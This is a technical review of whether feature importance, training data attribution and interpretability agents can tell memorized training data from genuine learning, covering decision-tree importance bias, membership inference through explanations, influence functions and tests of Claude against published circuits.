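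None of these dataset studies reports that comparison. Friedman and colleagues came closest, because they also tested new bracket sequences from the same source as the training data. Nearly all of these sequences had new patterns, and the results were almost identical to those for long sequences with new patterns. So an explanation can fail on unseen data from the same source if that data is varied enough. But they don't report how well the simplified models matched the original on the training sequences. An equally poor match there would mean that exposure made no difference. A much better match could mean that the simplification fitted those sequences too closely, or that the original model processed them differently because it had seen them.

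## Do feature importance scores change between training data and unseen data?

Suppose a table has eight records, four labeled "yes" and four labeled "no", and the only feature is a random ID number, different for each record. A decision tree, which repeatedly splits records by their feature values, can get all eight right by splitting on the ID until every group has a single label. The standard importance score for trees then assigns all the importance to the ID. On new records, the tree is right half the time, and shuffling their IDs doesn't lower its accuracy.

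This tree has memorized eight labels, and a researcher who trusted the importance score would conclude that ID numbers predict the label. Statisticians have shown mathematically how this bias arises in decision trees. The evidence for neural networks is weaker and comes mostly from privacy research.

### Three ways to score a feature

*Impurity-based importance* is the standard score for trees. Impurity measures how mixed the labels in a group are. In the Gini version, it is the chance that two random draws from the group have different labels. If $p_k$ is the share of records with label $k$, then

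$$H = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

For the eight records, $H = 1 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.5$, and for a group with only one label it is 0. Each time the tree splits a group on a feature, that feature gets credit for the drop in impurity, weighted by the group's share of all records. In the example, the credits add up to 0.5, the full initial impurity. A random forest combines many trees grown on different random samples of the records and averages each feature's score over them.

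*Permutation importance* is the drop in a model's accuracy after shuffling one column of the data. On the eight training records, shuffling the IDs lowers the tree's accuracy from 100 to 50 percent on average. On new records, accuracy is 50 percent with or without shuffling. The ID's importance is therefore 50 points on the training records and zero on new ones.

*SHAP values* divide the credit for a single prediction among the features. The method adds the features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the prediction, and averages over every possible order. With $d$ features, the value for feature $i$ is

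$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right],$$

where $f(S)$ is the prediction when the model has only the features in $S$. For an overall score, researchers usually average the absolute values over many records. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, the example tree predicts 0.5 on average, so the ID gets +0.5 or −0.5 for every record. This is as true of new records as of old ones, because SHAP explains what moves a prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

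### Why trees overrate useless features

Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, generated 1,000 records with labels assigned by coin toss. One feature was a continuous number, and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the features could predict the label, but all five got impurity-based importance scores above zero, and features with more categories scored higher. When Zhou and Hooker made the two-category feature predictive, its correlation with the label had to exceed about 0.2 before it ranked first.

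The bias comes from how trees grow. At each split, the algorithm tries many features and cutoffs and keeps the one that best separates the training labels. In a small group, some cutoff on a feature made of random numbers will separate the labels by luck, and a feature with many values offers more cutoffs. Since a split never raises impurity, these chance gains add up with no losses to offset them. Zhou and Hooker compare this to testing a model on its own training data.

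Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved that the bias grows as leaves shrink. Leaves are the final groups into which a tree sorts the records. Let $G$ be the combined importance of all the useless features. Even for the tree in which $G$ is largest, its expected value is at most

$$C\,\frac{d \log(np)}{m},$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $p$ the number of features, $d$ the maximum depth of the tree, $m$ the smallest leaf allowed, and $C$ a constant. Reducing the smallest leaf from 50 records to 5 raises this limit at least tenfold, because trees with smaller leaves also tend to be deeper. For data with no useful features, Li and colleagues also proved a lower limit proportional to $\log(p)/m$, so the dependence on leaf size is real. That lower limit applies only to fairly large leaves. But if a tree with no useful features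 keeps splitting until every leaf has a single label, the useless features share credit for all the variation in the labels, as the ID did. The proof assumes that useless features are independent of the useful ones, which often isn't true of real data.

Their correction relies on another way to write the impurity score. Let $f_k(x_i)$ be the total change in the tree's prediction for record $i$ at splits on feature $k$, and let $y_i$ be the record's label. The score for feature $k$ is then

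$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f_k(x_i)\,y_i.$$

The tree learned $f_k$ from the same labels that appear in this formula. Each tree in a random forest is trained on a sample that leaves out about a third of the records, and Li and colleagues compute the average over these "out-of-bag" records instead. For the eight training records, the formula gives $4 \times 0.5 / 8 = 0.25$, which is the variance of the labels. Among new records with the label "yes", the ID raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half, so the average is zero.

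They tested several scores on 1,000 simulated records with 5 useful and 45 useless features, and on fruit fly genome data with simulated labels. The table gives the AUROC for classification. AUROC here is the chance that a score ranks a random useful feature above a random useless one.

| Importance score | Simulated, leaves of 1 or more | Simulated, leaves of 100 or more | Genome, leaves of 1 or more | Genome, leaves of 100 or more |
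|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Impurity, corrected | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Permutation | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The impurity score usually ranked useless features above useful ones when the trees had the smallest leaves. The simulation was deliberately hard, because the useful features had few possible values and most of the useless ones had many. The bias was smaller on the genome data.

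Using unseen records was not enough. When Li and colleagues simply recalculated the drop in impurity on out-of-bag records, the AUROC in the first column was only 0.18, because splitting any set of records almost always lowers its impurity a little. Permutation importance also used unseen records and did no better than guessing in most of these tests, because the forests predicted so poorly that shuffling a feature could hardly reduce their accuracy.

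Zhou and Hooker's correction replaces impurity with the chance that a training record and an unseen record in the same group have different labels. In the ID example, this chance is 0.5 before the splits and 0.5 on average afterwards, so the ID scores zero.

### SHAP values and passenger IDs

SHAP values have the same problem in a milder form. In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020), a random forest predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID can't help predict survival for new passengers, but both the impurity score and SHAP gave it sizable importance. Permutation importance on out-of-bag records did not.

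Loecher also repeated the simulation with 50 features. SHAP had an AUROC of 0.56 on the records each tree had trained on and 0.73 on out-of-bag records, while the impurity score had 0.10. The forests were the same and the records were sampled at random, so neither distribution shift nor difficulty can explain the large gap between the two SHAP results. Few comparisons of explanations on exposed and unseen data are this well controlled.

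However, the passenger ID kept a substantial SHAP score even on out-of-bag records. This can happen because, as in the eight-record example, the ID still moves the predictions, but not in the right direction. The spurious score disappeared when Loecher multiplied each SHAP value by the record's label before averaging, as in Li and colleagues' formula. A researcher who only moves a SHAP analysis to unseen data may therefore still see high scores for features that the model uses to recall training labels.

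Other models and scores can show the same gap. *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, an example in the documentation of the machine learning library scikit-learn, uses a random forest and data that include a column of random numbers. The forest classified every training record and 81.7 percent of the test records correctly, yet the random column ranked first by impurity score. It also ranked much higher by permutation importance on the training records than on the test records. In *Feature Importance*, Molnar (2019) trained a support vector machine on 200 records with 50 random features. Many of the features looked important on the training records, but almost none did on new ones.

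Molnar is unsure which of the two results is better. The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. Scores from training records can accurately describe how the model reproduces those records, and they mislead only when someone uses them to judge how it handles new ones.

### Explanations that reveal training records

In a *membership inference attack*, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Such attacks matter here because they can succeed through explanations only if the explanations differ between training records and others. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tried this on neural networks. For most of their tests they used gradient explanations, which score each feature by how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly:

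$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Their attack calculates how much these scores vary across the features of one record, and classifies the record as training data if the variance is below a threshold. The reasoning is that training pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training records. The model is confident near such a record and its output is almost flat, so every feature's gradient is close to zero. An unseen record is more likely to lie near a boundary, where small changes to its features affect the output more.

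The table gives the accuracy of the models and whether the attack worked.

| Dataset | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Attack beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 100 | 75 | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98 | 52 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 97 | 29 | No |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 93 | 53 | No |
| Hospital (diabetes patients) | 64 | 61 | No |
| Adult (census records) | 85 | 85 | No |

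The last two models hardly overfitted, meaning they did about as well on new records as on training records. The image models overfitted heavily, but gradient variance differed so much between images that these differences hid any effect of membership in the training data.

Shokri and colleagues also varied the number of features in artificial data. With up to about 100 features, gradient size had almost no relation to membership. A relation appeared at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 features, then weakened as the models began to fail even on their training data. Attacks also improved with more passes through the training data. The difference in explanations therefore comes mainly from overfitting, and some models don't have it at all.

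The difference in scores between training and unseen data may also matter less for interpretability than for privacy. An attack that used the whole explanation to identify training records did only slightly better than one that used just the variance, and the sum of the absolute gradients worked as well as the variance. Most of the detectable difference therefore seems to be in the size of the scores, with little sign that different features rank highest. The explanation also added no detectable benefit when the attacker already knew the model's error on the record. Gradient explanations of training records may differ only because the model is more confident about those records.

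Memorization can make features look more or less important, depending on the type of model. Memorized labels inflate a tree's impurity scores, but a network's gradients shrink around records it has fitted closely, which lowers importance scores based on those gradients.

### Newer attacks

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, re-ran the attack on newer image models with seven explanation methods. They also ran a later attack, which changes the pixels an explanation marks as important and tracks the model's confidence, and introduced a third attack. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven methods. Guessing would score 50 percent. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign photos.

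| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | 59–62 | 71–78 | 50–66 |
| Changing important pixels | 63–66 | 85–90 | 61–62 |
| Ben Hmida and colleagues | 63–79 | 78–91 | 62–98 |

The first row shows that the original attack can work on images after all. It can also work with SmoothGrad and LIME, two methods that query the model on many altered copies of the input. Shokri and colleagues had found no leak from either. But the original attack identified only 0.1 to 0.6 percent of the training images when the threshold was set to flag 0.1 percent of unseen images by mistake.

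The highest numbers, in the last row, are weak evidence about exposure. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained their attack on explanations of training images and of unseen images from a different distribution, so it may have learned to recognize distribution shift. When both sets of CIFAR-10 images came from the same distribution, the attack identified at most 0.52 percent of training images at the strict threshold, compared with up to 10.4 percent when the distributions differed. They also reported the best of 20 runs.

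Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) describe a similar problem with the attack that changes important pixels in *SoK*, a review of privacy attacks that use explanations. A version that changed regions of the image without using any explanation also did much better than older attacks, so much of the improvement came from querying the model repeatedly. They argue that the attack should be compared with the same attack without the explanation. They also report that outliers and difficult records tend to leak more than others. An average over a dataset could therefore hide a large effect on a few records, which may be the ones the model has memorized.

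Membership is a measure of exposure, though, and none of these attacks shows that the model had memorized a record it identified.

### A watermark the model never saw

All of this assumes that importance scores depend on what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that five popular methods for explaining image classifiers depend on it surprisingly little. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photos:

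- a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats;
- the same watermark on half of each;
- no watermark.

The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar test photos but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If importance scores show what a model relies on, the watermark should score much higher in these networks than in the others.

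Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. In all three groups of networks, this ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one. Whether the test photo had a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, and whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2 to 3 percent. The importance maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model.

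In another test, the researchers reversed the color encoding so that dark pixels had high values instead of bright ones. The photos looked the same and the networks classified them equally well, but with several methods the watermark now lowered the importance scores of the area it covered instead of raising them. This is strong evidence that those methods respond to the pixel values themselves.

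Training did have some effect. The watermark scored highest in networks that had never seen one. When these were compared with the networks trained on evenly spread watermarks, exposure explained 10 to 33 percent of the variation, a larger effect than that of whether the watermark was useful. But a watermark is a new kind of content for a network trained without it, so this is distribution shift rather than evidence about memorized photos.

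The study covers one type of network and two image tasks, uses each method's default settings, and tests a learned shortcut instead of memorization. By analogy, though, importance scores could hide memorization. If a network had memorized the label of one particular dog photo, a heat map could still highlight the dog because the dog has sharp edges. Shokri and colleagues argue that when a model has in effect memorized its training labels, an explanation that shows no sign of this is flawed.

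### What carries over to text

None of the nine membership inference studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed used text, so the evidence about language models is indirect. In a math problem the model has memorized, a character's name or an odd phrase could act like the ID in the earlier example, because it identifies the problem. Changing it might stop the model from recalling the answer. In an unseen problem, the model's answer should depend heavily on the numbers and very little on the name.

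Schaeffer and colleagues came close to such a test when they reworded leaked MATH problems and the models' high scores disappeared. But like the weak forests, their models trained without the test set had almost no accuracy to lose, so the experiment can't show how much wording affects a model that solves problems properly.

The mathematics for trees depends on leaf size, so it doesn't apply to language models. Language models also have no out-of-bag records unless researchers hold out some items at random. Shokri and colleagues trained most of their networks for at least 50 passes through small datasets. A language model may be trained on a leaked question only a few times, so its gradients could differ much less between leaked and unseen questions, except perhaps after heavy fine-tuning.

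Even a large difference might not be visible. If gradients shrink around memorized text as they did around training records, every word's score would be lower, but the proportions between scores might stay the same. Researchers often rescale each explanation before comparing it with others, as Clark and colleagues did when they divided by the average for the whole image. Rescaling would remove this difference, so the heat map of a memorized question could look like that of any other question.

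## Does training data attribution find what taught the model, or copies of the question?

Training data attribution seems better suited than feature attribution to detecting memorization, because it searches the training data itself. If a test question leaked into that data, the copy often appears near the top of the list of influential examples. But many attribution scores partly measure how similar an example is to the question, so a copy can rank first even if the model learned nothing from it.

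### Why a copy tends to score highest

Influence functions usually take the model's loss on a test question, called the query, as the output to explain. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score of training example $z$ for query $q$ as

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

$L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how the loss on $z$ changes as each of the model's weights changes. $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. The formula has two stages:

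1. $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ estimates, up to a constant, how the weights would move if $z$ dropped out of training. They move further in flat directions, where the other examples do little to hold them in place.
2. Multiplying by $\nabla L(q)$ estimates how much this movement would raise the loss on the query. A positive score means that $z$ helped the model with $q$.

If $z$ is an exact copy of $q$, the two gradients are identical. Let $u_z = H^{-1/2}\nabla L(z)$, and define $u_q$ in the same way. The score is the dot product $u_q \cdot u_z$, so a copy scores $|u_q|^2$, which can't be negative. An example with a larger gradient can still score higher. If $u_q = (2, 0)$, the copy scores 4, but an example with $u_z = (6, 5)$ scores 12.

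To stop examples with large gradients from dominating the list, Sindlinger and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, which turns the score into a cosine. The copy now scores 1, the highest possible value, and the other example scores about 0.77. A copy would score 1 whatever the model learned from it, even if it had never been in the training data, because the calculation only compares gradients in the finished model.

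Gradients shrink as the loss on a text approaches zero, as they did around the training records in Shokri and colleagues' networks. Without scaling for gradient size, copies of a thoroughly memorized question may therefore score lower than unrelated examples with large gradients.

In practice, a leaked question is usually part of a longer document, and researchers must approximate $H$ and compress the gradients, so a copy won't always rank first. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. Some newer methods avoid this assumption by following training step by step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared scores from such methods with actual retraining, leaving one example out of one training step and rerunning the rest of the training.

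For GPT-2, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.37 to 0.48 when the method assumed a simpler optimizer than the one used in training, as existing methods do. It rose to 0.73 to 0.84 when the method modeled the real optimizer. For Llama 3.2 1B, even the improved method reached only 0.28 to 0.67. In the smaller image models, the scores were also less accurate for examples followed by many more training steps, which suggests that tracing text from early in a long pretraining run may be less accurate too.

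### Near-duplicates share the credit

Removing a memorized question from the training data may have little effect if similar texts remain. Suppose the data contains five versions of a question, and the model's loss on the question is 3.0 if it was trained on none of them and 1.0 if it was trained on at least one. Removing any single version leaves the loss at 1.0, so each has an influence of zero, even though together they lowered the loss by 2.0.

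Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect by retraining instead of estimating it from gradients. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. The influence of $z$ on $q$ is then

$$\bar{L}_{\text{without } z}(q) - \bar{L}_{\text{with } z}(q),$$

where $\bar{L}(q)$ is the average loss on $q$ across the models trained without or with $z$. Of the 1,500 pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were five versions each of 100 pairs, one with the original answer and four with a single random token replaced. Self-influence is the influence of a pair on itself.

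| | Unique pairs | Pairs with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one (BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The models reproduced the answers in pairs with near-duplicates much better than those in unique pairs, but the pairs with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence. A researcher who used self-influence to measure memorization would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

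The ratio in the last row could help detect the problem, since a value close to 1 means that another example has about as much influence as the top one. Meeus and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 photos. Among photos with above-average self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a near-copy in the dataset. The near-copy's influence was 0.6681, and the photo's influence on itself was 0.6680.

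Leaked benchmark questions will often have near-duplicates in the training data, since Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate of every MBPP item in Olmo 3's. Those duplicates were much less alike than texts that differ by one token, so attribution methods may split the credit among them less evenly. Still, if a researcher removes a leaked question, retrains the model and sees no change, the model may have memorized the answer from other versions of the question. Testing that would require removing all the versions together.

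A cosine score could rank all five near-duplicate versions of a question at the top of the list, while retraining could make all five look unimportant.

### A planted leak

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution can find leaked questions when researchers know where those questions are in the training data. They fine-tuned nine versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text mixed with 22, 45 or 68 MATH problems, each copied 100 times. The models solved 81.8 to 89.7 percent of the leaked problems on average, depending on how many had leaked, but only 9.7 to 11.5 percent of 500 others.

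Dagli and colleagues conclude that the leak caused memorization rather than a broad improvement in math, because the original model had solved 12.8 percent of the 500 other problems. That is mostly right, but the leaked problems did help the models keep some general ability, since a model fine-tuned on web text alone solved only 2.4 percent.

For each leaked problem, the team checked whether an attribution method could pick out its copy in the training data. They used three methods:

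- **LoGRA** is an influence function that uses compressed gradients.
- **STRIDE**, their own method, learns small changes to a model's activations that imitate training on particular subsets of the data. It then works out which individual examples best account for the effects of those changes.
- **AirRep** is a text encoder that compares the query with each training example. The team used a version trained in advance, which had no access to the contaminated models.

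LoGRA found 62.1 percent of the copies, and STRIDE found 32.6 percent. Together they found 74.2 percent, although this figure covers only seven of the nine models. Random choice would have found about 1 percent.

These figures count a copy as found if its score was among the 100 highest or the 100 lowest. In one model with 45 leaked problems, LoGRA ranked 15 copies near the top and 12 near the bottom, with large negative scores. The other 18 scored close to zero. Someone who trusted the signs would conclude that 12 of the copies had made the model worse at the problems they contained. But by the formula, an exact copy can't score below zero. The query and its copy may have been processed differently, or approximation errors may have dominated the scores.

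STRIDE's scores are never negative, so its lowest scores are zeros. The team also counted copies with the lowest scores as found, so part of the gain from adding STRIDE may come from copies it scored as having no influence. With 100 copies of every problem, a low score for any one copy may be correct, because removing it would leave 99 others.

AirRep found the most copies, ranking 91.9 percent of them in the top ten. It did about equally well whether or not the model had memorized the problem, finding 89.8 percent of the copies when it had and 94.2 percent when it hadn't. AirRep used no information about what the models had learned, so it could only match text. Finding a copy therefore shows that the question was in the training data, but not that the model memorized it or used it to answer.

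Dagli and colleagues report this split only for AirRep. The same split for LoGRA and STRIDE would be more informative, because those methods do use the contaminated model. If they found copies of memorized problems much more often than copies of the others, that would be evidence that they detect an effect of training. A separate test on models trained from scratch gives some reason to doubt that they do. STRIDE predicted how training on different subsets would change the model, but its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.18 with the measured changes, and the other methods tested did worse.

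### What high-scoring examples have in common with the query

Training examples can also score highly because they share a word or topic with the query, even if they don't contain what the model needed to learn. Sindlinger and colleagues tested for this by controlling what was in the training data. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and followed three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and remove the sentences that contain it. Train one model on all the data and another on what remains.
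2. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. For these items, the model's success probably depends on the removed sentences.
3. Score about five million training sentences for each of these items, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

The grammatical patterns included reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself") and sentences like "There are few cars" (not "There are all cars"). To cancel out similarity unrelated to the property, the team ranked sentences by a difference:

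$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, \text{correct version}) - I(z, \text{incorrect version}).$$

In most of the tests, sentences with the property had larger differences on average than other sentences. Results for the top ten sentences were less consistent. With the best method for each pattern, up to 86 percent of them had the property for "there are" sentences, but only up to 30 percent did for reflexive pronouns. A simple word search found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time.

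Most of the other top sentences shared something relevant with the query. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". But the scores also followed exact wording. For reflexive pronouns, fewer than 3 percent of the retrieved sentences that had the property used a different form from the one in the query. This is partly reasonable, because a model has to learn "himself" and "herself" separately.

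Facts were harder to trace. At best, 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, in a model trained on a large collection of openly licensed text, and 26 percent did in a model trained on Wikipedia. For one method on Wikipedia, 19 percent of the top ten mentioned both parts and 66 percent mentioned only one. About 22 percent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling gradients to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

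A sentence that mentions only Paris may still have helped the model. For less common names, the team's filter removed such sentences too, so losing them could have caused the second model's failure. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 points, which left 52 facts to test in one model and 261 in the other. The models were small, and the team trained each one only once.

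The study has no leaked test questions, so it applies to memorization only by analogy. It suggests that documents with high scores are usually relevant in some way, but that the top documents for a fact often don't state it. A researcher who found many pages about France among the top results couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the model had memorized "The capital of France is Paris" or had learned to associate "France" with "Paris".

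### Tracing a question to its source

Attribution can also miss a source that is known to be in the training data. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) chose 40 math and physics papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They used two questions for each paper. One was the abstract with a few important terms blanked out, and the other was a multi-step problem that a language model had written from the paper. For each question, they used an influence function to rank 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers.

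| Source paper's rank | Fill-in-the-blank (%) | Generated problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5 | 17.5 |
| In the top three | 100 | 25 |

So generated problems are much harder to trace to their sources, even though the model had been exposed to all of those sources. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model recalls the papers when it fills in the blanks but not when it answers the generated problems.

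The result could also come from shared text. A fill-in-the-blank question repeats nearly the whole abstract, so its gradient should resemble the paper's whether or not the model has memorized the missing terms. A text-similarity method like AirRep would probably find most of these papers too, but the experiment didn't include one. The generated problems share far less text with their sources and are also a different task, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from wording alone.

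When the influence function doesn't rank the source paper highly, there are at least two possible reasons. The paper may not have helped the model with that problem, or it may have helped in a way the method can't detect. Retraining without the paper could distinguish the two, but the team didn't do this. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a benchmark is uncontaminated just because attribution finds no source for its questions. The search would also be harder in practice, since a real training set has far more than 10,000 documents.

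Another common check for contamination, comparing a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, has a similar weakness. Researchers often treat a drop as a sign that the older questions leaked. On fill-in-the-blank questions from 400 papers, accuracy after the cutoff was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower in three models. On problems generated from the same collection of papers, it was 2.2 points higher on average across eight models. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may still be contaminated even if its accuracy doesn't drop.

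A better test of attribution needs sources that share few words with the question. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier built such a test from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. It includes paraphrases that keep the source's information and decoys on the same topic that lack the answer. A method that only matches wording should rank some decoys above the paraphrases.

### Which examples build a circuit?

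In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) asked which training examples led a model to develop a particular component, rather than which led it to give a particular answer. They studied two kinds of attention head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. If the text has contained "A B" and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one.

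They replaced the query's loss with a measure $f$ of how well the head does its job, and used only the head's own weights, $h$:

$$I_h(z) = -\nabla_h f^\top H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_h L(z).$$

The minus sign is there because a higher $f$ is better, whereas a higher loss is worse. For induction heads, the team measured $f$ on random blocks of tokens repeated several times. A training example is very unlikely to contain the same random block, so this method largely avoids ranking copies of the query first.

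The examples with the highest scores for induction heads were repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". The team checked the scores by retraining the models over the period when the heads develop, either blocking learning from the highest-scoring examples or adding extra copies of them. These changes involved at most 10 percent of the examples. Blocking the examples delayed the heads' development or weakened the heads for a time, and adding copies made them develop sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen examples had little effect. In the 14-million-parameter model, examples chosen for one induction head also affected the others.

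This is much better evidence than a high score alone, because the team changed the training data and observed the predicted result. It also shows what a general mechanism looks like under attribution. High-scoring examples changed how quickly the heads formed, but no small group of them was essential. The heads eventually reached similar strength whichever examples the team had blocked or added, and they kept developing even when the team blocked learning from a random 95 percent of the examples during that period.

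By contrast, a circuit that only retrieves leaked answers should lose those answers or fail to form when the leaked questions and their near-duplicates are removed from training, however much other text the model learns from. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, since induction heads copy from the prompt and don't depend on a stored answer. But their method could be used to test it by finding a circuit on leaked problems and then retraining the model without any version of those problems. If the same circuit still formed and worked on new problems, leaked answers would be a poor explanation for it.

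## What if the AI system doing the interpreting has memorized the answer?

AI agents now carry out interpretability research, so memorization can occur in the agent as well as in the model under study. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), for example, agents propose explanations for features in Gemma 2 models, test them on new prompts, and search for further features. Researchers often evaluate such agents by checking whether they reproduce published findings. An agent that saw those findings in training could score well by recalling them. The findings are then the memorized test data, even if the model under study has memorized nothing.

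### Grading an agent against published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it redo six published circuit analyses. In two of them, a model picks the right name to complete a sentence. In the other four, the tasks are choosing a year later than a given one, completing acronyms, recalling an object's color, and tracking which item is in which box. The circuits have between 8 and 64 components.

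The agent didn't have to find the circuits. It received the list of components and 20 example prompts, then studied one component at a time:

1. Read the latest experimental results.
2. Propose several hypotheses about the component's role.
3. Request new experiments (attention patterns, the logit lens or activation patching) on the original prompts or on new ones.
4. Repeat until one hypothesis seems well supported, then write a short description.

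This took 14.2 tool calls per component on average. Claude then grouped the components by function. For comparison, in a "one-shot" system, Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote each description in a single pass.

GPT-5 acted as judge, matching each description to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The team computed three scores:

- **Component functionality:** the share of components whose description the judge matched to the right published group.
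- **Cluster functionality:** the share of components in each of the agent's groups that belong to the published group the judge chose, averaged over groups.
- **Component assignment:** the overlap between the agent's groups and the published ones after pairing them in the best possible way. This score doesn't use the judge.

Both systems scored fairly well but seldom perfectly, and the agent did about as well as the one-shot system. Some tasks are easy to score well on. For example, in the circuit for choosing a later year, the published analysis puts all eight attention heads in one group and all four MLP blocks in the other, so a system could sort every component correctly by type alone.

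A mismatch doesn't always mean that the agent was wrong. A model can contain many circuits for one task, and the published labels can be doubtful. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of 150 text samples.

### Reciting the circuit

The best known of the six tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once in it. This is the task for which Chen, Jin and colleagues found two circuits with little overlap.

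Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. The response they print puts 16 of the circuit's 18 heads in their published groups. It omits the other two, which push the model away from the correct name, and adds two heads to a group where they don't belong. In its preliminary notes, Claude wrongly wrote that the model should predict the repeated name, but its final answer got this right.

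This is direct evidence that Claude had memorized the finding. GPT-5 had memorized some of it too, since it named several heads and roles correctly and misplaced others. A judge that has memorized the circuit might match a description to a group by the head's number rather than by the description's content. The agent's descriptions can include that number, and the printed description of head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) does. The team did not test whether this affected the scores.

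The agent's ordinary output showed little sign of this. Claude did not mention recognizing the task, and most descriptions avoided the original paper's terms. Both systems also made mistakes on a circuit that Claude could largely recite. One of the few clues was a one-shot description of head 9.9 that used the paper's term "name mover". A researcher who looked only for perfect scores or the paper's terms could easily have concluded that Claude was working from the experiments alone.

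Claude could also come close by guessing. When asked several times about the circuit for tracking items in boxes, it always responded that it didn't know of one, then outlined how such a circuit might link each item to its box, store the link, and look up the item when the prompt names a box. This broadly agrees with the published account, but it was probably a guess, because Claude suggested that retrieval typically happens in layers 8 to 11, while the published heads that fetch the item are in layers 14 to 29. Asking a model to recite a finding can therefore reveal memorization, but a model that can't recite the finding may still produce a good answer without experiments.

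### Shuffling the evidence

To see whether Claude was using the IOI experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$\text{result shown} = (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the results are intact, and at $\alpha = 1$ they are pure noise. Both systems' accuracy barely changed up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and fell sharply above it. If Claude had relied only on memory, accuracy should have stayed about the same at every level, so memorization alone can't explain how well the systems did.

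The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret because Claude may have remembered the roles and needed only a hint from the data, or the results may have remained readable. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the name still gets at least 0.32, while shuffling typically gives about 0.48 to some random word. In a single prompt, the random word looks more important. Over ten prompts, the random word keeps changing but the right name always gets about a third of the attention, so the pattern can still be found. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the name's guaranteed share is only 0.08, which is much easier to miss.

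The curve could therefore be flat even if Claude had never seen the IOI paper. A similar curve on a circuit that Claude can't recite would show that memory isn't needed to explain the flat part, but the team ran the test only on IOI.

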